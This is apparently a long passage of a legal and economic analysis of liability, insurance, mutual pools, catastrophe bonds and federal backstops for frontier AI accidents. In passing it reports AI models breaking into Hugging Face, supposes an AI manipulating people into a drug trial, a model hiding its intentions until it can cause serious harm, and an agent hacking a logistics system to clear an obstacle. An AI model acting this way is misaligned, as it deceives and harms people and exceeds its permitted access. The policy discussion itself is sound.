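The danger that an insurer will hold back safety improvements is greatest if it covers the whole industry and victims have to prove negligence. Courts often judge care by comparing a company with common practice in its industry. If the insurer's engineers discover a much better way to monitor AI agents and a few developers adopt it, the others will look careless without it, and the insurer may owe more on their policies. A sole insurer could therefore save money by not sharing the discovery. Under strict liability, a developer's liability wouldn't depend on what its rivals did, so the insurer would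 gain from spreading the improvement.

Exclusive liability might also encourage insurers to give safety advice. American courts have sometimes held insurers liable for inspecting a client badly, which gives insurers a reason not to inspect. If the law makes only the developer liable, its insurer can inspect without becoming a defendant.

### A mutual for AI companies

If ordinary insurers refuse to sell $2 billion policies, an insurance mandate could stop frontier development, which Trout does not want. Trout prefers a mutual owned by the developers, like the one that insures American nuclear plants against damage to the plants themselves. The mutual would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers. If the developers failed to set one up, regulators could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurance companies can be forced to join.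 Trout expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents than the mutual would.

Insurers set up the American nuclear liability pool in 1956, before the law required plants to buy insurance. Trout cites the pool as a precedent for compulsion, but it is better evidence that insurers will voluntarily pool a frightening risk when they expect steady customers and a limit on liability.

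In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) present the mutual as a way to govern the industry. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

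That is a reasonable criticism of settlements, and the shipping clubs and the nuclear industry show that firms will accept inspection from a body they own. The comparison with shipping is limited, though, because a club has thousands of ships and can expel one owner without losing much income. If a mutual with five members expelled one, it would lose about a fifth of its income, and the other four would be shutting down a competitor.

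Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, takes shipping clubs as a model but proposes a very different design, with separate mutual pools for finance, health care and human resources. Both the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them would belong. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year, so that careful companies could not stay out and leave the pool with only the bad risks.

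Someone harmed by a hiring system would claim from the human resources pool and would not have to prove fault or work out whether the vendor or the employer was responsible. The pool could then recover the money from a member that had broken the pool's rules or concealed a known flaw. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above $500 million.

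These pools would suit harms that are common in a sector, such as discrimination against job applicants, but they would be a poor fit for frontier accidents. OpenAI's models were not working in any sector when they broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face was not a patient, borrower or job applicant. No pool would obviously cover a claim for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Afroze's plan also lets victims avoid choosing between developer and deployer only because both pay into the pool, so victims would still have to sue a company outside it in the ordinary way.

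### Making competitors pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would keep the existing rules on who is liable, but if the liable developer ran out of money, all the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest of the damages. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, through which American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

Suppose one of five developers causes the $20 billion accident and has only $5 billion to pay for it. The other four owe the remaining $15 billion. Friedman would divide it according to how risky each company is, using figures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. If the shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the companies would owe $6 billion, $4.5 billion, $3 billion and $1.5 billion.

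The four now have a reason to care about the fifth company's monitoring system, which costs $10 million a year and saves its owner only $4 million but saves the other four a total of $12 million (0.08% of $15 billion). If the four paid $7 million of the cost, all five companies would be better off. Friedman expects developers to make such deals, including agreements to share tools for detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems. These tools are otherwise hard to profit from because rivals can copy them. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman presents the firms' freedom to choose their own precautions as one of the rule's main virtues.

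The bargain depends on each developer knowing what the others are doing. But AI companies guard the details of their models, and Friedman's rule would not by itself let them inspect one another or expel anyone. Nuclear companies gained that kind of influence through an inspection body that they effectively had to join to stay insured. Friedman suggests that developers could form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more coverage to members that take extra precautions.

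The formula for dividing the bill is weaker because it relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is. Two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one took far more care, much as the owners of well-run and badly run tankers pay the same reinsurance rate.

Critics might object that companies will take more risks if competitors share the bill. Friedman's main answer is that competitors should pay only after the responsible company has used up everything it has, so its motive to be careful would be no weaker than it is today. But bankrupting a developer might interrupt useful safety work or deliver its technology to a less careful buyer. Friedman therefore considers starting the shared payments earlier, as a loan that the responsible company would have to repay.

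The rule also depends on the law that makes a developer liable. If victims can rarely prove their cases, a company will rarely owe the excess, and its rivals will have little to fear. A strict liability law would have to be passed before the rule or with it.

### Federal reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Other proposals focus on the losses above the developer's policy. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool and federal reinsurance. In an earlier draft, the pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would take the extreme ones. In nuclear law, by contrast, the industry's shared layer pays for the largest accidents, and the public pays, if at all, only after that. Stetler's version would therefore leave more of the worst losses with taxpayers and give developers less reason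 to watch one another.

CSIS prefers the nuclear order. It draws on a July 2026 report by 37 people from insurers, brokers, research groups and AI companies. The report outlines a first layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The federal government would pay only for damage above both. A pool of that size could cover all or most of the $20 billion accident without public money.

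The federal government already backs terrorism insurance under a law passed after the September 11 attacks, but the July report warns that this program works as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. CSIS wants Congress to prepare an AI backstop now and phase it in after collecting data on incidents.

The law would have to define exactly which events qualify. CSIS recommends naming the type of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who decides whether an event qualifies. The pharmaceutical company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024. AI accidents could lead to the same dispute, since states also use AI agents for hacking, as in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

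CSIS also recommends licensing independent organizations to verify AI systems, so that insurers can see what they are covering. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such organizations in a pilot starting in July 2027. The licensing idea came from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS study.

Investors could supply some of the money instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the entity releases the money to pay for the damage and the investors lose it. Victims would not depend on an insurer's willingness or ability to pay, because the money would already be set aside.

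Reti and Weil estimate the price of the bonds by assuming that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand an extra four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. A developer's annual payment would therefore be 10% to 14% of the sum covered. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could together support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million, which would cover at most 2.5% of the damage from a $20 billion accident. Reti and Weil think a mandate and growing confidence could raise the total to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

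The terms for releasing the bond money trade off speed and accuracy. If investors lose their money only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. Releasing it after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be quicker, but the payout might not match the harm people suffer. The bond could also pay out once AI-related losses across the industry passed a set total, but then a careful developer's bonds could pay for a careless rival's accident.

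To encourage safety, Reti and Weil would link the bonds' interest rate to an independent index of each developer's practices. The index does not exist yet, although several organizations already test models for dangerous abilities. Without it, the bonds would spread the loss but not reward anyone for preventing it.

The table compares the main features of these plans.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who is liable | Limit or amount of cover | Who pays first | Who pays above that |
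|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout (2024) | A Critical AI Occurrence | The developer alone | Limit well above developers' assets | Pooled insurers or a mutual | Government |
| Trout (2025) | Named catastrophic risks | Developers, preferably under strict liability | Cover of about $2 billion or more | A mutual, or a compulsory pool of insurers | Undecided |
| Afroze | Harm by AI in a covered sector | The sector's pool, with recourse against careless members | No overall limit given | The sector's pool, up to $50 million | The other pools, then reinsurers |
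| Friedman | Damages a developer cannot pay | Whoever existing law reaches, then its rivals | None | The responsible developer | All other frontier developers |
| Stetler | Losses from frontier AI | Developers | No amounts given | Private insurers and an industry pool | Federal reinsurance |
| CSIS | A certified AI catastrophe | Whoever existing law reaches | About $500 million, then tens of billions | Private cover, then an industry pool | Federal government |
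| Reti and Weil | A court award, measured event or industry loss total | Whoever existing law reaches | $350 million to $500 million at first | Bond investors | No one named |

### Weil's case against a limit

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, agrees that developers should be strictly liable but opposes capping what they owe. *Your AI Breaks It?*, his paper, compares training a frontier model to blasting with dynamite, an activity so dangerous that American law makes people pay for the harm even when they were careful. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, but it probably would not examine the most important decision, which was to release a model that nobody fully understood. Similarly, after a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

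Strict liability alone does not deter the largest disasters, because a developer bankrupted by liability for a million deaths would lose no more if it caused two million. An even worse disaster might leave no courts to order payment.

Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, by imposing punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer serious side effects. The company would compensate those patients and also pay punitive damages for the risk it took by using a system willing to deceive people, since a more cunning one might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

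The extra payment depends on how often such warnings occur. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 0.01% chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is $100 million a year.

| Smaller accidents per disaster | Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Payment needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $1 billion |
| 10 | 0.1% | $100 billion |

A large developer could pay $1 billion, but none could pay $100 billion, so the threat of having to pay that much would not work. Weil accepts that the plan fails if warnings are rare, and in that case would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

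The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some kinds of AI failure produce warnings, but others may not. A model that hides its intentions until it can do serious damage is one of the main dangers Weil wants to deter, and the one least likely to cause a small accident first.

American courts might also refuse to award the full amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. If victims of a warning accident lost $20 million, that rule of thumb would allow less than $200 million in punitive damages, not the $1 billion in the example. A court would also need a credible estimate of the risk of a disaster that had not happened, which insurers also find difficult to produce.

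Weil objects that a nuclear-style limit on liability suits a law meant to compensate victims, not one meant to prevent accidents. Nuclear regulators know how to make a reactor safe and can order companies to do it, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a frontier model safe, so preventing AI accidents depends more on liability. If liability makes a project unprofitable, Weil sees that as a sign that its risks exceed its benefits.

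Trout replies that a liability limit above a developer's total assets barely weakens its motive to be careful. That answer is convincing for a single huge accident, and a $1 billion punitive award would fit under a $200 billion limit. It doesn't work for a low limit, such as one equal to a $2 billion insurance policy, because a few large awards for smaller accidents could exceed it.

Congress could combine the two plans by capping compensation but not punitive damages. Many states do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so developers would face the threat of paying them out of their own money. The cap could keep premiums for the compensation policy affordable.

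Under the combination, a developer that owes an extra $1 billion for a near-disaster would have a strong reason to conceal how near it was. Several of the insurance proposals depend on companies reporting near-disasters, and CSIS wants the law to protect some of those reports from use in court. A court could not easily impose Weil's damages without those reports.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

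Insurers have almost no catastrophic claims from frontier AI on which to base prices, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to have great difficulty telling safe developers from dangerous ones.

Trout concedes much of this but argues that insurers have coped with known dangers that they could not measure well. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks cost insurers more than $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid claims equal to only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Insurers did badly when they had not anticipated the danger. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers took heavy losses, partly because courts rejected exclusions that the insurers had expected to protect them.

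The cyber figures are weaker support than they seem, because cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding or strictly limiting coverage of catastrophes, which Trout's mandate would forbid. The pandemic example is more useful, and suggests that regulators should name the AI disasters they have in mind before insurers write policies.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) recommends that the federal government require insurers to price hypothetical scenarios for the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to do for terrorist attacks. An insurer that worked through an attack on a power grid could find out how many of its policies would have to pay out. It would learn less about how likely the attack was, so the exercise would be more useful for preventing an insurer from failing than for setting a fair premium.

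Even crude premiums would give a developer a reason to expand more slowly if they rose with the amount of AI it deployed. They would not reward better safeguards, but the insurer could encourage those through conditions on coverage.

Better records would help too. CSIS and the July industry report both recommend that the National Institute of Standards and Technology collect anonymous reports of AI incidents, as is done for near misses reported by American pilots. Illinois will require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Such reports would show how often safeguards fail, but not how often a failure leads to disaster.

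Tracing harm to a particular model remains difficult, especially if the model contributed to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. Reddy suggests requiring developers to disclose more and letting courts presume in some cases that the model caused the harm.

### One flaw and thousands of claims

Channeling could help insurers manage the risk that one fault in a popular model harms many of their customers at once. If every claim goes to the developer's policy, the insurer knows the most it can lose. If each deployer has its own policy, the same fault could trigger all of them, and an insurer might not find out until afterwards how many of its customers used the model. The damage is the same under either rule, so channeling protects insurers from unexpected losses but doesn't provide more money for victims.

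An AI mutual would still have very few members to share the loss. They also train their models in similar ways, so a weakness in one company's model might exist in the other members' models. Five policies of $2 billion could then all pay out in the same year. The clubs and the nuclear pools deal with this by buying reinsurance or collecting money from members after an accident.

Collecting money after an AI disaster would be risky because the disaster would probably also lower the value of every AI company. Reti and Weil raise this problem for their bonds, since investors might lose money on the bonds and on technology shares at the same time. They suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. A developer that owed billions under Friedman's rule would have no such protection, and its share price would fall just as it had to raise the money.

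Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, scholars of insurance and accident law, wrote in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. They note that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. They may well be right about ordinary business claims, but the cyber market still offers little cover for catastrophes. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies worth billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

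A free federal backstop has value to the companies it protects even in years without an accident, and it can make them and their insurers less careful. CSIS therefore goes too far in answering that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right and it never pays out. Congress could avoid these problems by charging for the backstop.

### New entrants and collusion

The largest developers could afford a premium of $120 million to $200 million a year, but most new ones could not. In 2024 Trout replied that high costs would probably leave only a few companies at the frontier anyway. That suggests the harm would be small, though it should still be addressed. The 2025 plan addresses it better by applying the mandate only to frontier companies and perhaps letting the required cover grow with a company's activity.

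Trout also argues that banning captive insurers helps smaller developers. If the largest developers could insure themselves, ordinary insurers might not create a product for the rest. A mutual that the largest developers controlled could also exclude smaller ones, so a statute would need to give new developers a right to join on fair terms.

The mutual would also bring together competitors who already have reasons to cooperate too much. They could use a safety standard to delay a rival's product, or agree to keep the standard low. Friedman believes courts would accept genuine safety agreements under American competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Afroze also wants partial immunity and says shipping clubs have long had it. But European regulators have investigated the clubs' pricing agreement several times, which suggests a narrower exemption that covers inspections,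 incident reports and safety research but not agreements about products or prices.

A monopoly insurer could overcharge its customers, so Trout suggests regulating its premiums or letting a mutual insurer compete with it. The insurer might also lobby against wider liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that one study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence.

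Effective private inspection might also give governments an excuse not to develop their own expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously but points out that insurers have sometimes helped regulators by pushing for safety technology, such as airbags, that governments later required. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* notes that American car insurers set up a crash-testing institute in 1959, almost a decade before the federal government acted. Those tests may have saved many lives, but the institute did not depend on making more drivers buy insurance, and one study found that doing so had increased traffic deaths. AI insurers could pay for shared research even if Congress never made insurance mandatory.

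### What developers and insurers have done

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to sell shares that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also disclosed that it has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and that its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This warning to investors does not endorse a mandate, but it undercuts any claim that the private market is already handling the problem.

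In 2024 Anthropic supported a much weaker rule than Trout or Weil wants. In a letter about a California safety bill, which Weil quotes, the company accepted liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall materially contributed to the damage. Victims would therefore have had to show something close to negligence. Weil objects that best practices may not be enough when nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe.

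Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the July 2026 report that sketched the industry pool, along with people from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Their participation does not commit their employers to paying for a pool. Trout's employer already requires certification, with independent tests every quarter, for its AI agent insurance policies. This is the closest existing practice to the inspections the proposals call for, but the company's largest policy is $50 million, a fortieth of what Trout would require.

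No frontier developer has publicly announced that it will join a mutual insurer. OpenAI has reportedly considered a captive insurer instead, which would not satisfy Trout's mandate. Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future settlements, according to CSIS.

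## Developer, deployer or operator: the cases compared

The cases differ in whom the law made liable, how much that party owed, who checked its work and what happened when the money ran out.

| Case | Liable party | Limit | Required cover | Who inspects | Effect on safety | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker conventions | Shipowner | Up to SDR 89.77 million; funds can raise the total to SDR 750 million | The owner's limit | Mutual insurers, classification societies, ports | Spills fell by over 90%; cause unclear | Most claims settle; the largest spills took many years |
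| US oil spills | Owner, operator and others | Set by tonnage, easily lost | The federal limit | Coast Guard, oil companies | Spills fell; cause unclear | BP's fund paid $6.2 billion within two years because BP was rich |
| US nuclear plants | Anyone legally responsible, but the operator's cover pays | About $16.3 billion | $500 million per site, plus premiums owed after an accident | Regulator, insurers, industry peers | Plants became more reliable; insurance's share unknown | Three Mile Island evacuees got money at once; health suits lasted until 2003 |
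| Japanese nuclear plants | Operator only | None | About $1.1 billion per site | Regulator | Did not prevent Fukushima | The state had to finance compensation |
| Michigan fuel tanks | Tank owner | None | At least $1 million per leak | Private insurers | 2,000 to 3,200 fewer leaks in eight years | Not measured |
| Texas oil wells | Driller | None | $25,000 for up to ten wells | Bond issuers | 65% fewer abandoned wells per lease among departing firms | Nearly 8,900 orphan wells remained in 2025 |
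| Cyber insurance | Whoever ordinary law reaches | None | None | Insurers, mostly by questionnaire | No measured improvement | Not measured |
| British self-driving cars | The vehicle's insurer first | None for injuries | Motor policy | Government, before authorization | No record yet | No record yet |

The two best-measured safety gains, in Michigan and Texas, came from changes in insurance or bonding that gave nobody immunity. They are better evidence for compulsory cover than for exclusive liability. Payment depended mainly on how much money someone had set aside or how wealthy the responsible company was. The record therefore can't settle whether the developer, deployer or operator of an AI system should be liable, and the choice has to rest partly on how the three differ.

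### Five questions for choosing the liable party

No AI company has all the practical advantages that made the shipowner an obvious choice to bear liability, so it helps to ask separately who can prevent the harm most cheaply, who knows the risk, who can pay, whom victims can identify, and whom an insurer can inspect.

Economists generally want liability to fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, argue that as AI systems act more on their own, control shifts from their owners and users to their producers. The driver of an ordinary car prevents accidents by driving well, but a shopkeeper who gives an AI agent a task may have nothing left to do after typing the instruction, so safety depends more on how the developer trained the model. Lawfare adds that developers choose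 the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across all their customers through prices.

Operators still decide whether to use an agent and which passwords to give it. Buiten and colleagues would therefore leave them some liability if they fail to install updates or use the system properly. They also suggest "autonomy labels", like the energy labels on refrigerators, to tell users how much supervision a system needs and to help courts divide responsibility. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* similarly points out that systems that are not fully autonomous still depend on the people around them to take care. The deployer can add precautions for all its customers at once, for instance by requiring an agent to get human approval before it runs code on someone else's computer.

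If liability depended only on who controls an AI system, companies would have a reason to give up control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. Courts would therefore need to ask what control a company could reasonably have kept.

The developer usually knows most about what a model can do, because it tests for dangerous abilities and sees how the model behaves across many customers. A retailer might notice one odd action that the developer could see in a thousand accounts. Segal (2026) argues that courts pay too much attention to the person who used the system last and too little to the organization that can observe risk on that scale. But the developer of a general-purpose model may know little about the setting in which it is used, such as which of a hospital's machines keep patients alive. Buiten (2024), in *Product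 liability for defective AI*, argues that courts should define a defect by how much control and awareness of the risk the producer and the user each had.

Liability can also discourage a developer from learning about its own model, because a test that reveals a danger can become evidence in court. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks no change in liability rules can adequately fix this, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers refused to cover a model unless its developer had run agreed tests.

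The developer is usually far better able to pay than the deployer or operator, at least for losses of up to a few billion dollars. However, a large bank running an agent may be richer than the company that sold it.

Victims may have trouble identifying the developer, deployer or operator. A crashed network, for example, doesn't show which model an intruder used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can often match an attack to a customer's account, but has little reason to disclose the match if it would be liable. A statute could adapt the EU's rule on withheld evidence and presume that a developer's model caused the harm if the developer withholds evidence of a match.

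Insurers can inspect a handful of developers much more closely than they can thousands of deployers. But an inspector at a developer's office won't see a deployer switch off an approval step. If the developer had to pay for the resulting accidents, it would have a reason to check on deployers itself.

The comparison favors holding the developer liable for severe accidents caused by a model's own behavior. For smaller accidents caused by poor supervision or a badly chosen setting, the deployer or operator can often prevent the harm at lower cost and afford to compensate those harmed.

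### Objections to strict liability for developers

Scholars disagree about whether strict liability suits losses that affect many people at once. Buiten and colleagues prefer it for rare failures that cause such losses, because a court needs to know only the damage. Under a fault rule, the court would have to estimate both the actual risk and the risk that would have remained with proper care.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* comes closer to the opposite view. Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI, without proof of fault, through a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation. One condition is that the remaining risk be insurable, with accidents mostly independent of one another. Logue therefore excludes financial advice, because a market crash hurts all clients at once and the adviser can't prevent it.

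A flaw in a frontier model could injure patients in many hospitals on the same day, which makes it hard to insure. But unlike a market crash, the flaw may be something the developer can prevent. That supports making the developer strictly liable, with the industry or the government sharing the losses that no single insurer can bear.

Geistfeld (2026) raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Even if strict liability reduces risk, it can leave the people it protects worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the added safety is worth. The objection is strongest where victims are also customers and pay for liability through prices. It is weaker for a hospital patient who never bought the agent.

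Langlais and Li study a monopoly that makes robots with a self-driving mode and a human-controlled mode. They find that the best combination of rules for output and for the development of autonomy depends on the size of the market, but that extensive strict liability never ranks first. Their ranking doesn't directly measure harm to victims, so it shows a possible drawback of strict liability but not that the drawback is too great.

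*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where several parties can each reduce a risk, any party the law shields from liability will invest too little in safety. This objection applies to shielding AI companies as well as charterers and nuclear suppliers.

### One accident under four rules

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to follow up on late deliveries. A logistics company doesn't answer, so the agent breaks into its scheduling system to move an order forward. The break-in disables a service that several hospital chains also use. Their networks shut down, doctors cancel operations, some patients suffer injuries, and the losses reach $3 billion.

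A software firm had sold the agent and let it run code on outside systems without human approval. The retailer had ignored two warnings about odd behavior. The developer of the underlying frontier model had seen in tests that the model tended to get around obstacles.

The retailer has $200 million in assets and $20 million of insurance, and the software firm has $50 million in assets and no insurance. The developer has $5 billion in assets, as in earlier examples, and a $2 billion policy where the law requires one. The example assumes that courts would allow claims for the whole loss, although many American courts would reject the hospitals' purely financial claims.

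Suppose a jury in a fault-based suit assigns 60% of the blame to the developer, 30% to the software firm and 10% to the retailer, and each owes only its own share. Colorado took a similar approach to discrimination claims over automated decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that the state's 2026 law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

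| Rule | Retailer and its insurer pay | Software firm pays | Developer and its insurer pay | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based suits, developer found careless | $220 million | $50 million | $1.8 billion | $930 million |
| Fault-based suits, developer not found careless | $220 million | $50 million | $0 | $2.73 billion |
| Exclusive operator liability | $220 million | $0 | $0 | $2.78 billion |
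| Exclusive developer liability, limited to the cover | $0 | $0 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Exclusive developer liability, no limit | $0 | $0 | $3 billion | $0 |
| Model's insurer pays first, then fault-based suits | $220 million | $50 million | $2 billion | $730 million |

Fault-based suits expose every company to liability, but what victims recover depends mostly on whether they can prove that the developer was careless. Failing to prove it would cost them $1.8 billion. If they did prove it, they would be paid in full in states that let victims collect all their damages from any careless defendant.

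Ramakrishnan proposes a way to make negligence claims more likely to succeed without strict liability. If a model behaves much as a human criminal would, the judge would let the jury find the developer negligent without further proof. The hospital accident would probably qualify, since a person who broke into the scheduling system would have committed a crime.

Exclusive operator liability does worst, compensating victims for about 7% of their losses. It makes the retailer more careful, but not careful enough. If the accident had a 0.10% chance of happening each year, removing the risk would be worth $3 million a year to society. The retailer and its insurer could lose only $220 million, so together they would pay at most $220,000 a year to remove it. The rule would affect the developer only if customers demanded safer models.

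Exclusive developer liability gives victims a much better defendant, but the outcome depends on whether the law caps that liability. If the cap equals the developer's $2 billion insurance policy, the developer would pay nothing itself. Without a cap, it would pay the last $1 billion. Either way, the retailer could ignore warnings without owing the victims anything. A right of recourse would restore some of its incentive to heed them by letting the developer or its insurer recover up to $220 million from it.

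Britain's rule for cars, under which the insurer pays victims first, would achieve little if it applied to the retailer's policy. Victims would quickly get $20 million, less than 1% of their losses, and would then have to sue for the rest. British motor insurance has no such limit for injuries, but a retailer worth $200 million could not buy $3 billion of cover.

In the last row of the table, the policy therefore attaches to the model, whoever is running it. The insurer pays $2 billion without waiting for anyone to prove fault, and the victims then sue the careless companies for the remainder. Their claims rank ahead of the insurer's, so they also collect the $270 million that the retailer and the software firm have. Under exclusive developer liability with the same policy, the victims would not get that money. In a smaller accident that the policy covered in full, the insurer could seek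 recourse against whichever company had been careless.

*Liability for Robots* suggests that a negligent operator or victim should bear the loss, and that the manufacturer should pay only if neither was negligent. This gives users a strong reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to develop safer machines. The rule suits accidents whose damages the operator can pay, but in the hospital case it would have a perverse result. Because the retailer had ignored two warnings, it would be liable in place of the developer, and the victims would collect $220 million. Had the retailer been careful, the developer would have owed the full $3 billion.

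### When contracts undo the legal choice

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if the parties can bargain easily, private deals can lead to the same precautions no matter whom the law makes liable. Suppose either of two precautions would prevent the hospital accident. The developer could retrain the model for $2 million a year, or the software firm could add a human approval step for $1 million.

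If the developer were liable for the full $3 billion, it would face an expected loss of $3 million a year. It could pay the software firm $1.5 million to add the approval step, and both would be better off than if the developer retrained the model. If the software firm were liable and could pay for the whole accident, it would add the step itself. The software firm adds the step under either rule, and the law affects only who pays for it.

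Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result in a model of one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. If a regulator moves part of an existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees, and safety spending doesn't change. Creating a new liability does change safety spending. It encourages spending by making each accident more expensive, but discourages it by lowering profits, which leaves the companies less to gain from investing. The first effect is larger if safety work can prevent most of the harm.

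Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, rather than catastrophes, and it leaves out bankruptcy. In the hospital case, the software firm can lose only its $50 million, which at a 0.10% risk comes to $50,000 a year, so it would not spend $1 million on an approval step. The developer would not pay for the step either if the law made only the software firm liable. The hospitals have $3 million a year at stake, but they have never heard of the retailer or its software supplier, so they can't strike a deal with either. The choice of who is liable matters most in cases like this, where the liable company is too small to pay for the harm and the victims are strangers.

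Contracts can also fail when safety requires both companies to take care. Suppose the retraining and the approval step work only together, and that they cut the yearly risk from 0.10% to 0.02%. That reduces expected harm by $2.4 million a year. If the developer's part costs $1.5 million and the software firm's part costs $0.5 million, both precautions are worth taking.

If the two companies split the liability equally, they would not take both precautions, even if both could pay. Each would save $1.2 million, so the developer would refuse to spend $1.5 million. If the developer bore the whole loss, it would have enough reason to do its own part and pay the software firm to do the other. But if the developer can't check whether the approval step is running, the software firm can take the money and leave the step off.

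Buiten and colleagues show that passing some of the liability to the second company doesn't solve this problem, because each company then bears only part of the loss. They suggest holding a company fully liable if it cannot prove that it took care, which would give every company a reason to keep good logs. They also calculate what a careless company should owe. If carelessness raises the chance of a €1 million accident from 3% to 5%, it accounts for two-fifths of the risk, so each careless company would owe €400,000. A court would need both percentages to calculate this, and nobody knows them for a frontier model.

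A developer could also use its terms of service to escape liability that the law meant it to bear, by requiring the software firm to reimburse it for every claim. After a $40 million accident, the developer would get all its money back. After the $3 billion accident, it would get back at most $50 million, or 1.7%. Reimbursement clauses can therefore shift the full cost of a small accident to the firm, but very little of the cost of a very large one. A legislature that wanted developers to bear the smaller losses too would have to restrict these clauses.

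### Deliberate misuse

Tanker law rarely has to deal with deliberate spills, whereas misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier AI. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though its model had done little more than a good teacher would.

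Limiting strict liability to dangerous abilities still requires deciding which abilities count as dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify. A model that finds flaws in complicated software is a less clear case, because defenders use that ability to repair the flaws. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets courts weigh such benefits against the danger.

The objection is weaker when a model causes harm that nobody asked for, as in the hospital accident. A statute could make developers strictly liable for those accidents and require victims of deliberate misuse to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Some cases would fall between the two, such as when a criminal tells an agent to make money and the agent chooses the victims itself.

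### Freely downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies the way a shipowner can call in a ship for repairs. It also cannot see what people do with the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The developer also collects no usage fees that could pay for insurance. Much the same problem would arise if thieves stole an unpublished model.

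Making the developer liable for every copy might end the publication of powerful models. That would remove benefits such as independent safety research and tools for defenders. Making only the person who runs the copy liable would often leave victims with a defendant who can't pay. A compromise would be to hold the developer liable for careless publication and require companies that run the model commercially to carry insurance.

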